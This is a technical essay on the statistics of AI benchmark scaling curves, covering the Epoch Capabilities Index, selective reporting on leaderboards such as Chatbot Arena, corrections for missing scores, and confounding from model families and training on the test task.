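The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which can compare models that share no benchmark if other models' scores link the benchmarks.

For example, suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and that the easy one has difficulty 0. Model A scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is logit(0.73) ≈ 1. Model B scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Its easy score gives it an ability of 2.9, and its hard score places that ability one unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3.9. Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 4.9. A and C are therefore 3.9 units apart, although they have no benchmark in common.

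B's score near the ceiling is the least reliable part of this calculation. If B had scored 97% instead of 95%, then B, the hard benchmark and C would all move up by half a unit. In practice, the index uses many connecting models and estimates all the values together, which reduces the error from any single score.

The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four rescaled scores between 10 and 90% to qualify, since scores near the limits give little information about its ability. The index also uses a qualifying model's other scores, clipped to between 0.1 and 99.9%. If a model has been run with several settings, the index uses its best score on each benchmark. The fit doesn't fill in missing scores. This works if scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done, but not if developers leave out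 their bad results.

Benchmarks can also differ in slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, about 145, but raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but is less useful for comparing models far from it.

Rescaling before the fit has a side effect near the floor. Like Truong and colleagues' method, the current index uses a beta distribution, with

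standard deviation = 2s · √(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If s is 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points at a rescaled score of 2%. But on a four-option test with 100 questions, guessing alone causes almost 6 points of noise there. The index would then treat a lucky guess as evidence of ability. A curve that starts at 25% avoids this because it doesn't assume that the noise disappears at chance level.

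Using whole benchmarks has other drawbacks. A benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice, even though the questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues also think their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models are still on the flat part of the curve. Few models have done well enough to show where the midpoint is.

### The scale has no natural unit

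IRT straightens scaling curves by using a scale on which the probability of a right answer follows a logistic function. Other scales fit equally well. For any strictly increasing function g, replacing every ability θ with g(θ) and every difficulty b with g(b) leaves all predictions the same, provided the formula for the probability of a right answer changes to match. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) discusses this objection, which goes back to the psychometrician Frederic Lord in 1975.

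Some changes of scale are harmless. Adding a constant or multiplying by one doesn't affect whether progress speeds up, and Epoch AI uses this freedom to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A curved g is different. Ho and colleagues found that their ability measure C roughly predicts METR's time horizon by

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

If the models' C rises steadily from 1.60 to 2.15 to 2.70, their horizon grows by larger and larger amounts, from about 4 minutes to 29 to 218.

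Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and treats a change in the trend's slope as a change in the speed of progress. The logistic function makes the scale linear in this sense. Going from 50% to 60% on a benchmark counts as 0.4 units divided by the benchmark's slope, while going from 85% to 95% counts as 1.2 units divided by the same slope. A straight line with cutoffs fitted the data about as well, and it would make the two gains equal.

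### Did progress accelerate in April 2024?

The objection matters for a prominent claim that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before and 15 after. On a different scale, the same results might show steady progress.

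It depends on whether the change was sudden. By the chain rule,

rate on new scale = g′(θ) · rate on old scale

The best model has almost the same ability just before and just after a sudden break. If g is smooth, g′(θ) is therefore the same on both sides and cancels out of the ratio, so the rate still jumps by a factor of 15/8 on *any* smooth scale. But changing the scale can remove a gradual acceleration. If ability grows as t², for example, its square root grows at a constant rate.

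The data don't show whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, follow a separate trend or whether progress accelerated smoothly. Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by how well they predicted later models. The best overall had separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. Simulations by Ho and colleagues are another reason for caution, because their method for finding breaks reported an acceleration in 38% of artificial data sets that had none. The method counted only accelerations of at least a factor of two, and the acceleration in the real data was slightly below that, at 1.95.

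Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models doesn't avoid the problem. Epoch AI later gave rates of 14 points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. If both rates were measured at the same level of ability, the comparison would hold on any smooth scale. But in Ho and colleagues' table of notable models, every reasoning model is above every non-reasoning model. The weakest reasoning model, o1-mini, is at 2.16, and the strongest non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, is at 2.09. The two rates would be equal on a scale where a point above that gap is worth 43% of a point below it.

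But someone would need a reason to choose such a scale. Time horizons are measured in a unit from outside the benchmarks, the time that people need for a task, and they show a larger acceleration. Even the logarithm of the time horizon shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because METR also estimates its horizons with a logistic curve.

A different explanation is that the tests changed. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that abilities are comparable across groups only if, among other conditions, the questions work the same way for each group. If newer benchmarks favor the skills developers trained into reasoning models, the index will rise faster without an equal gain in other skills.

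In Epoch AI's analysis, the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index all accelerated, but the WeirdML index, built with a similar logistic model, did not. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The evidence therefore supports a claim of faster progress in those two fields better than a claim about AI capabilities in general.

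## What happens when only the best results are reported?

Correcting a score for the test's limits doesn't help if the score was picked for being high. If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the best result, that result is partly due to luck, and how much depends on the number of versions tested.

### The bias of a maximum

Suppose that N variants of a model all have the same true level μ, and that each measured score has independent noise with standard deviation s. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. All N scores are at most x with probability F(x)ᴺ, so the best score exceeds the true level on average by

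E(best) − μ = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)ᴺ) dx

Wherever F(x) is between 0 and 1, F(x)ᴺ is smaller than F(x), so the integral is positive for any N of 2 or more. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give this proof. With normally distributed noise, the integral is s times a number that depends only on N:

| Variants | Bias in standard deviations | Bias with 3 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
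| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 points |

Three points is roughly the noise of a 280-question test at 50% accuracy. The independence assumption matters because variants that answer the same questions share some of their noise, which doesn't help one variant beat another. If half of the noise variance is shared, the bias for ten variants falls from 4.6 to 3.3 points.

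The slope of a scaling curve changes only if the number of variants changes with size. Take three models whose true scores rise by ten points with each tenfold increase:

| Relative size | True score | Best of 1, 10 and 100 variants | Best of 100, 10 and 1 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 60% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The slope is 13.8 points instead of 10 if the larger models have more variants, and 6.2 if the smaller models do. If every size has the same number of variants, the slope is right but the whole curve is too high.

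Small open models usually get more attempts than large ones because they cost less to modify. In Zhang and colleagues' table of popular base models up to June 2024, 167 variants derive from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 26 from the 70-billion-parameter version. With 3 points of noise, the best score among 167 variants is biased upward by about 2 points more than the best among 26.

In practice, variants also differ in ability. If their true levels have standard deviation t, the winner's expected lead over the average variant is √(t² + s²) times the number in the first table, and a share t²/(t² + s²) of that lead is real. With t = s = 3 points and ten variants, the winner leads by 6.5 points. On a fresh test it would keep about half of that lead because of regression to the mean.

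### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the organization LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

and β is a model's strength. It then rescales β to resemble a chess rating. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the comparisons.

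Singh and colleagues collected battles from January to March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to name their developer. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

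They also tried the strategy themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another release scored 1059 and 1097, with nine ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but ordinary noise is enough for selective reporting to inflate a score. A developer who saw both scores and reported only the higher one, 1069, would gain 8.5 points over their average without improving the model.

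The size of the effect is harder to settle from the paper, because its simulations give about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena replies that the numbers in the original plot came from a normal distribution whose arbitrary variance determined the result. LMArena's own simulation gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

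A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest score among 50 equally able variants would be about 14 points too high, and the highest among 27 about 13. An error of that size implies a win rate of roughly 52% against an equally strong opponent, instead of 50%.

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes this luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. I think that's a good answer for someone choosing a chatbot, provided the developer releases the version it tested. It doesn't help someone drawing a scaling curve, because the best of 27 variants and another developer's only attempt are different kinds of data point, even if both scores are accurate.

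LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this does not address the problem, because the developer can look at all the private scores before deciding which model to release.

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and infer that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

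New votes shrink the bias. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena plans to label the score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. But if the score still includes 2,000 votes from the private test, the new votes only halve the bias.

### Best settings and missing benchmarks

Selection can also happen within one model. For its index, Epoch AI takes a model's best score across settings, such as thinking effort or the company hosting the model, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. If more thinking reliably helps, the highest score mostly reflects a real advantage of that setting. But if four settings are equally good and each score has 3 points of noise, keeping the best score adds 3.1 points on average. Recent reasoning models tend to have more settings than older models, so this practice could slightly steepen a trend over time.

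A developer can go further and use a different model for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team did this for Llama 4 and that the results "were fudged a little bit". An average of such scores doesn't describe any model that a person could use.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Both benchmarks are close to saturation, which is an innocent reason to drop them, but the paper notes that cost or strategy could also explain an omission. *GardenBench* (2026) goes further and claims that providers publish the benchmarks on which they do well and don't disclose weaker results.

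There is little direct evidence of how often a missing score was a bad one. Ho and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by estimating models' abilities from nine benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a result at least once, and again from ten for which none had. They found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting or of tuning models to the test. But the comparison used few benchmarks, and it would miss inflation that raised every developer's scores on the first nine equally, because the fit would make those benchmarks appear easier.

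Other checks address different problems. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) tests its rankings by removing models at random, which doesn't simulate developers withholding bad results. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects benchmarks that appear in at least two of five recent release reports. This is a sensible way to find influential benchmarks, but it misses any that all five developers chose to leave out.

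### When missing scores change the slope

Let f(x) be the average score of all models of size x, and let ε be one model's deviation from it. The average among *reported* scores is

E(score | x, reported) = f(x) + E(ε | x, reported)

If the last term is zero, missing scores only reduce precision. If the term is the same at every size, they raise the curve without changing its slope. If it changes with size, the slope is wrong.

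Suppose that models of each size vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that developers publish only scores above 50%:

| Relative size | Average of all models | Share published | Average of published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 55.3% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 58.0% |
| 100 | 60% | 84% | 62.9% |

The slope falls from 10 points to 3.8 because the few small models that pass the cutoff are unusually good for their size. If developers instead published only the models that scored above average for their size, the average at every size would rise by 8 points and the slope would stay at 10.

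One remedy is inverse-probability weighting. If a quarter of small models and all large ones have published scores, each published small model counts four times. This corrects an average over all models when scores for some types are published less often. It assumes that every type of model has some chance of being reported, and that among models with the same known characteristics, reporting doesn't depend on the score. The second assumption fails in the example. Every published model of a given size gets the same weight, so the average at the smallest size stays at 55.3%.

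James Heckman's selection model, from 1979, tries to correct for this. It has one equation for reporting and one for the score:

reported if w·γ + u > 0

score = f(x) + ε

Here w contains whatever influences reporting, γ contains the weights on those influences, and u and ε are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If σ is the standard deviation of ε, then

E(score | x, w, reported) = f(x) + ρσ · λ(w·γ)

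where λ(v) = φ(v)/Φ(v) is the inverse Mills ratio, the normal density divided by the cumulative probability. A researcher first estimates γ from all models, including the ones without scores, and then adds λ to the regression as an extra variable. In the example, reporting depends entirely on the score, so ρ = 1. For the smallest models λ is 1.525, and 55.3 − 10 × 1.525 gives back the true 40%.

In practice nobody knows ρ or the cutoff. To estimate them reliably, the researcher needs an instrument, a variable that affects whether a score appears but not how high it is. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, shows how much depends on it. In his simulation with ρ = 0.9, he looked at the region where selection had removed most of the data and checked how often 90% prediction intervals contained new outcomes:

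| Method | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% |
| Weighting with the exact probabilities | 43.1% |
| Heckman's two steps, with an instrument | 88.9% |
| Heckman's two steps, without an instrument | 40.3% |

Weighting made things *worse*, because it gave the most influence to the points that had needed the most luck to be observed.

Howe also applied Heckman's model without an instrument to published results from the website Papers with Code. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ went to its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. He suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. I doubt release dates would work, since newer datasets tend to come with newer and better models.

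Calculating bounds requires fewer assumptions. Suppose a test has score limits of 25% and 95%. Half of the small models report scores, which average 45%, and 80% of the large models report scores, which average 60%. If every missing score could be anywhere between the limits, the average for all small models is between 35% and 70%, and the average for all large models is between 53% and 67%. The gain from size could then be anywhere from −17 to +32 points. If unreported models are no better on average than reported ones of the same size, the gain is between 8 and 25 points. These ranges are wide, but they show how much the apparent 15-point gain depends on assumptions about the missing scores.

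The best remedy is for one outside body to test every model. Epoch AI runs 13 of its index's benchmarks itself and takes the results of 32 from external leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older ones such as MMLU and GSM8K, it relies on developers' own scores. An outside evaluator needs access to the models and a setup that suits all of them, and it can't test models that a developer never released.

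### The 98th percentile instead of the maximum

Zhang and colleagues want a curve of strong results but try to make it less dependent on luck. They ask what score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute after post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Many models in their data share a base model, and therefore have the same pre-training compute, but differ in post-training.

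The mean is unsuitable for this purpose because careless post-training lowers it. The maximum rises with the number of attempts, and a single unusual model can determine it. For example, Benchmaxx, a model built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The next-best scores among models from the same base were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why, but overfitting to the benchmarks or leaked test questions could explain the gap.

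They therefore estimate the 98th percentile. With normal noise of 3 points, it lies 6.2 points above the average whether there are 100 models or 1,000. To fit it, they minimise the pinball loss. If r is the observed score minus the curve, then

loss = 0.98 · r if r is positive, and 0.02 · |r| if r is negative

A model ten points above the curve costs 9.8, and one ten points below costs 0.2. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for each model above it and costs 0.02 for each model below it. These balance when 2% of the models are above. (The actual fit uses a smoothed version of this loss.)

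The curve itself is a sigmoid in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz), with β ≥ 0

where y₀ is the lower limit and y₀ + L the upper one. The main data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran thousands of open models on the same six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next one.

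| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Test on the next period |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | some drift |
| BBH | 70% | within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | within 2 points |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | clear drift |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | within 2 points |
| GPQA (science) | 42% | within 2 points |

"Within 2 points" refers to coverage, the share of new models that score at or below the curve, which should be 98%. This test is weaker than it sounds, because coverage can't exceed 100% and so even a curve that is far too high misses the target by only two points. Coverage of 96% also passes, but it means that twice as many models as intended beat the curve. The pinball loss does penalise a curve that is too high, and it also stayed stable on the four benchmarks.

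The sigmoid's average calibration error on later models was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. These results give little reason to prefer a more complicated curve, but the sigmoid is only modestly better than the flat line on this measure.

The tests also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared. They show that a curve often stays valid for another three months, but not whether it can predict the performance of a model larger than any in the data.

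On MATH, even the time between periods was a problem. The 54% in the table comes from a single fit to all periods. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens also uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, but the size-and-date model gives an attainable score of 94% for recent models of that size.

Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, released as late as March 2026. The old curves remained above the best new scores, with exceptions mainly on MATH. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success, which it is if the curves are treated as upper limits. But the result is slightly odd for curves that estimate the 98th percentile, since about 20 in every 1,000 models should beat them. The reason may be that the two groups of models differ, as many of the new ones were included because they had the most likes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

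### What a high quantile inherits from the sample

Leaving out poor results shifts a high percentile less than it shifts the mean. Suppose that scores for models of one size are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that only the best half are published. The mean rises by 2.4 points, but the 98th percentile rises by only 0.8, because the 98th percentile of the published half is the 99th percentile of all models. If only the best tenth are published, the mean rises by 5.3 points and the 98th percentile by 2.5. Adding many poor variants of a popular base model lowers the percentile instead.

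Measurement noise can still inflate the estimate. If all models of one size were equally able, the 98th percentile of their scores would be two standard errors above their true level. With fewer than 50 models at some level of compute, fewer than one should lie above the curve, so the estimate there depends on the top score or on the curve shape the researcher chose. This matters most for large models. In the leaderboard data, base models with about 70 billion parameters have only 10 to 26 variants each per period. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be above their estimate if some type of model is underrepresented.

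### Which forecasts can use the best results?

A safety team that wants to know whether *any* model will soon pass a dangerous threshold should look at the best results. More attempts do make an exceptional model more likely, so the forecast should account for the number of attempts. The team should still retest the top-scoring models on new questions, to remove the effect of luck on their scores, and it should be careful if developers have recently begun testing many more variants.

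The same curve is misleading for a developer who wants to know what score to expect from ten times as much compute. By definition, only 2% of comparable models exceed the boundary, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a level that one can expect to reach "with high probability". If each attempt were a random draw from those models, a developer would need 35 attempts for an even chance of beating the boundary and 149 for a 95% chance. A skilled team should do better than a random draw, though the curve doesn't show by how much. The median of comparable runs is a better guide for a single planned run, but unreported failures distort it more. In the example where only the best half of runs are reported, the median rises by 2 points.

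## What happens when models of different families and dates share one curve?

A curve through models from several developers could have the wrong slope even if every developer published every result, because the large models on it usually differ from the small ones in more than size.

Suppose that an older family of models scores 40% at 10²² FLOP and 45% at 10²³, while a newer family scores 60% at 10²³ and 65% at 10²⁴. Both gain 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and at equal compute the newer family is 15 points ahead. With log compute first, the four points are (22, 40), (23, 45), (23, 60) and (24, 65). Their averages are 23 and 52.5, so the least-squares line through all of them has

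slope = [(−1)(−12.5) + 0 + 0 + (1)(12.5)] / [(−1)² + 0 + 0 + 1²] = 12.5

The line fitted to both families rises two and a half times as fast with compute as either family does on its own. It still fits fairly well, explaining 74% of the variation. Extended to 10²⁵ FLOP, it predicts a score of 77.5%, but the newer family would reach only 70%.

Statisticians call this confounding. Family membership affects the score and also goes together with compute, so the line credits compute with some of the family's head start. How much depends on the mix of models:

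pooled slope = slope within families + gap between families × d

Here d is the slope of a line fitted to family membership (0 for older, 1 for newer) against log compute. In the example d is 0.5, and 5 + 15 × 0.5 = 12.5. The same two families can produce almost any impression of what compute does:

| Older family observed at | Newer family observed at | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10²², 10²³ | 10²³, 10²⁴ | 12.5 |
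| 10²², 10²³ | 10²², 10²³ | 5 |
| 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ | 10²² | 0.9 |
| 10²³, 10²⁴ | 10²², 10²³ | −2.5 |

In the last row, more compute seems to make models worse, although both families improve with it. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

The usual remedy is to give each family its own starting level, score = α_f + β log C. This recovers the slope of 5 exactly in every row of the table. In the third row, the slope comes entirely from the older family, because the newer one has only one model. If every family had only one model, it would be impossible to separate the effect of family from that of compute.

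A forecaster may reasonably extend the pooled slope to predict next year's best models, because those models will probably have both better recipes and more compute, and the slope reflects both. But it would be a mistake to promise 12.5 points to a developer who plans to use an old recipe with ten times the compute.

### Training on the test task

A newer family's head start can come from better architecture, cleaner data, or practice at the kind of task on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the effect of such practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from training on leaked test questions and don't regard it as cheating. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 put instructions paired with answers into the pre-training data, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose data mixtures by checking which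 ones raised benchmark scores.

The study covers 56 base models (models without further training as chat assistants), from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Technical reports started to mention such practices in late 2023, so the researchers split the models at November 2023 and fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, r is chance level, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The threshold cₑ is the log compute at which scores leave the floor, and ε is noise. The term that matters here is θ, the gap between newer and older models with the same compute. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

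They then fine-tuned all 56 models, which means training them a little further, on the same task data. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and the gaps nearly closed. The same fine-tuned models also took five harder benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gap before (points) | Size of gap after (points) | Still significant? |
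|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | no |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | no |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | yes |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | no |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 | yes |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | no |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | no |

The two remaining gaps may reflect a mismatch between the practice data and the tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, but most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap by two thirds, from 4.9 points to 1.6, compared with one third on the ten-option version. The remaining 1.6 points were no longer significant. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for MATH, whose questions contain far more typeset equations than the practice problems, but they didn't test it.

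Changing the question format gives better evidence about what the newer models had learned. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text) are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the full text of each option. Newer models had no significant lead under this "cloze" scoring. When the researchers listed the same options as A to D and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, switching from letters to cloze scoring reduced their lead to 0.8 points. Memorized questions would probably have helped in both formats, so much of the lead on MMLU seems to come from skill at picking a letter.

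The researchers also created the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups, nearly all of that lead disappeared.

The date is only a label for differences in training. When the researchers split the same 56 models by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese were 9.2 points ahead on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. These gaps also vanished after fine-tuning. An analyst who considered only language would have seen what looked like a large benefit from Chinese text.

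### Thresholds that move with practice

Practice also changes where an ability seems to emerge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of multiple-choice questions and refitted the MMLU curve each time:

| Practice questions | Compute at which MMLU scores leave the floor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
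| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

After practice, the compute threshold fell by a factor of 23, and a straight line in log compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. On GSM8K, 320,000 practice problems lowered the threshold from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A plot that mixes families with different amounts of practice has no single threshold. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, performance jumped between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP when the model had to pick a letter, but not under cloze scoring. This difference also matters for the dispute over emergent abilities. The jump remained under the Brier score. Since the questions were the same, small models may have had some of the relevant knowledge before they could express it by picking a letter.

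### What a score means after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes the models more comparable, but it changes what the test measures. A base model's score reflects how well it answers a question when given a few examples, while a fine-tuned model's score reflects how well it answers after training for that type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that the resulting curves describe specialist models, which they think may be preferable for some purposes, including safety.

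The change seems fairly harmless on MMLU. The practice data was about 30 million tokens from other tests, which is unlikely to teach a model 57 subjects, and the cloze results support the same conclusion without any fine-tuning. GSM8K is harder to interpret because 600,000 math problems can teach mathematics as well as the answer format. If newer models had learned that mathematics during pre-training, their 19-point lead was a real advantage for anyone who needed math problems solved, and fine-tuning hid it by teaching older models the same mathematics.

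The method also assumes that practice saturates, meaning that a model that has had plenty gains nothing from more. Otherwise, newer models would keep an advantage because they had more practice to begin with. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite the older models' success in catching up as evidence of saturation, but this reasoning is partly circular because the assumption is meant to explain that result.

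Two other worries have better answers. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, and compute accounted for nearly all the variation on MMLU, so fine-tuning didn't just make all the models equal. The choice of learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, also doesn't seem to have favored the older models. The standard rate made Qwen 2 and four other recent models worse, so the researchers lowered it for them. When they gave every newer model the best of five rates, the gap on MMLU was still only half a point.

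The correction requires suitable training data and a lot of compute. Fine-tuning the 56 models took roughly 10,000 hours on H100 processors, and outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a proprietary model this way.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues don't try to make the families equal. Their observational scaling laws let each family turn compute into ability at its own rate, then assume that the same abilities produce the same scores in every family:

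S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

score = σ(β · S + α)

S is a short list of abilities. The rate θ_f and the starting level ν_f belong to family f, while β and α belong to the benchmark and are the same for all families. (The fitted formula also has a factor to adjust the range of the sigmoid, but it came out as 1 in most cases.)

To obtain S, they apply principal component analysis to the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They keep three sums. The main one gives every benchmark a positive weight, from 0.55 for GSM8K and 0.45 for MMLU down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA. Because S comes directly from published scores, the method works even for models whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4.

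The families' rates differ a lot. With each tenfold increase in compute, the main component rises by 0.52 for Llama 2, 0.43 for Qwen 1.5, 0.17 for Pythia and 0.13 for Meta's older OPT models. To put them on one axis, Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each model. Using only the main component, with x as the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the fitted lines are

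Llama 2: 0.52x − 0.92

Qwen 1.5: 0.43x − 0.52

A Qwen 1.5 model with 10²³ FLOP has x = 2 and a value of 0.34. Llama 2 reaches 0.34 at x = (0.34 + 0.92)/0.52 ≈ 2.42, or about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The Qwen model therefore counts as having 2.6 times its actual compute. The full method makes the same conversion using all three components, weighted for the benchmark.

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and left GSM8K out of the ability measure, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy.

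| Task | Error using training compute | Error using abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| 3-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| 2-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. On two benchmarks for AI agents, they predicted the top models' scores from those of weaker models. The errors were about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard, but the only held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

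These predictions are impressive, but the method predicts a strong model's score on one task from that same model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so somebody must already have trained and tested it. This makes the comparison in the table uneven, because the alternative used only the model's compute and fitted one curve to all families. Predicting the score of a model that doesn't exist yet requires its family's θ_f and ν_f, which nobody knows for a new family. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't carry over directly to decisions about pre-training.

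### What the family rates and the main component measure

The family rates may partly reflect training on the test task. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, the two benchmarks with the largest weights in the main component. A family that scores at chance on both can hardly rise on that component, even if it learns more with more compute. After fine-tuning, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed very similar curves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that training on the test task may be the main reason families differ in efficiency.

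Kearns, who argues that the main component largely stands in for model size, has a second objection. Principal component analysis treats all variation in the scores as ability and has no term for error. If a benchmark's odd answer format trips up some models, the method counts the damage as a lack of ability. Factor analysis, which psychologists use for the same purpose, separates the two:

scores = loadings × abilities + error

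Kearns compared principal components with a factor analysis in which a model's size affects its ability. He used 4,395 models' scores on 19 subtasks of BBH. He left out one subtask at a time, fitted the relation between ability and that subtask to the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on a logit scale, was 1.16 for his factor analysis, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

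The difference between his model and the component method wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and 70% of it comes from one subtask, about sequences of events in time. Without that subtask, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. This is weak evidence that allowing for error improves predictions, though doing so is still sensible.

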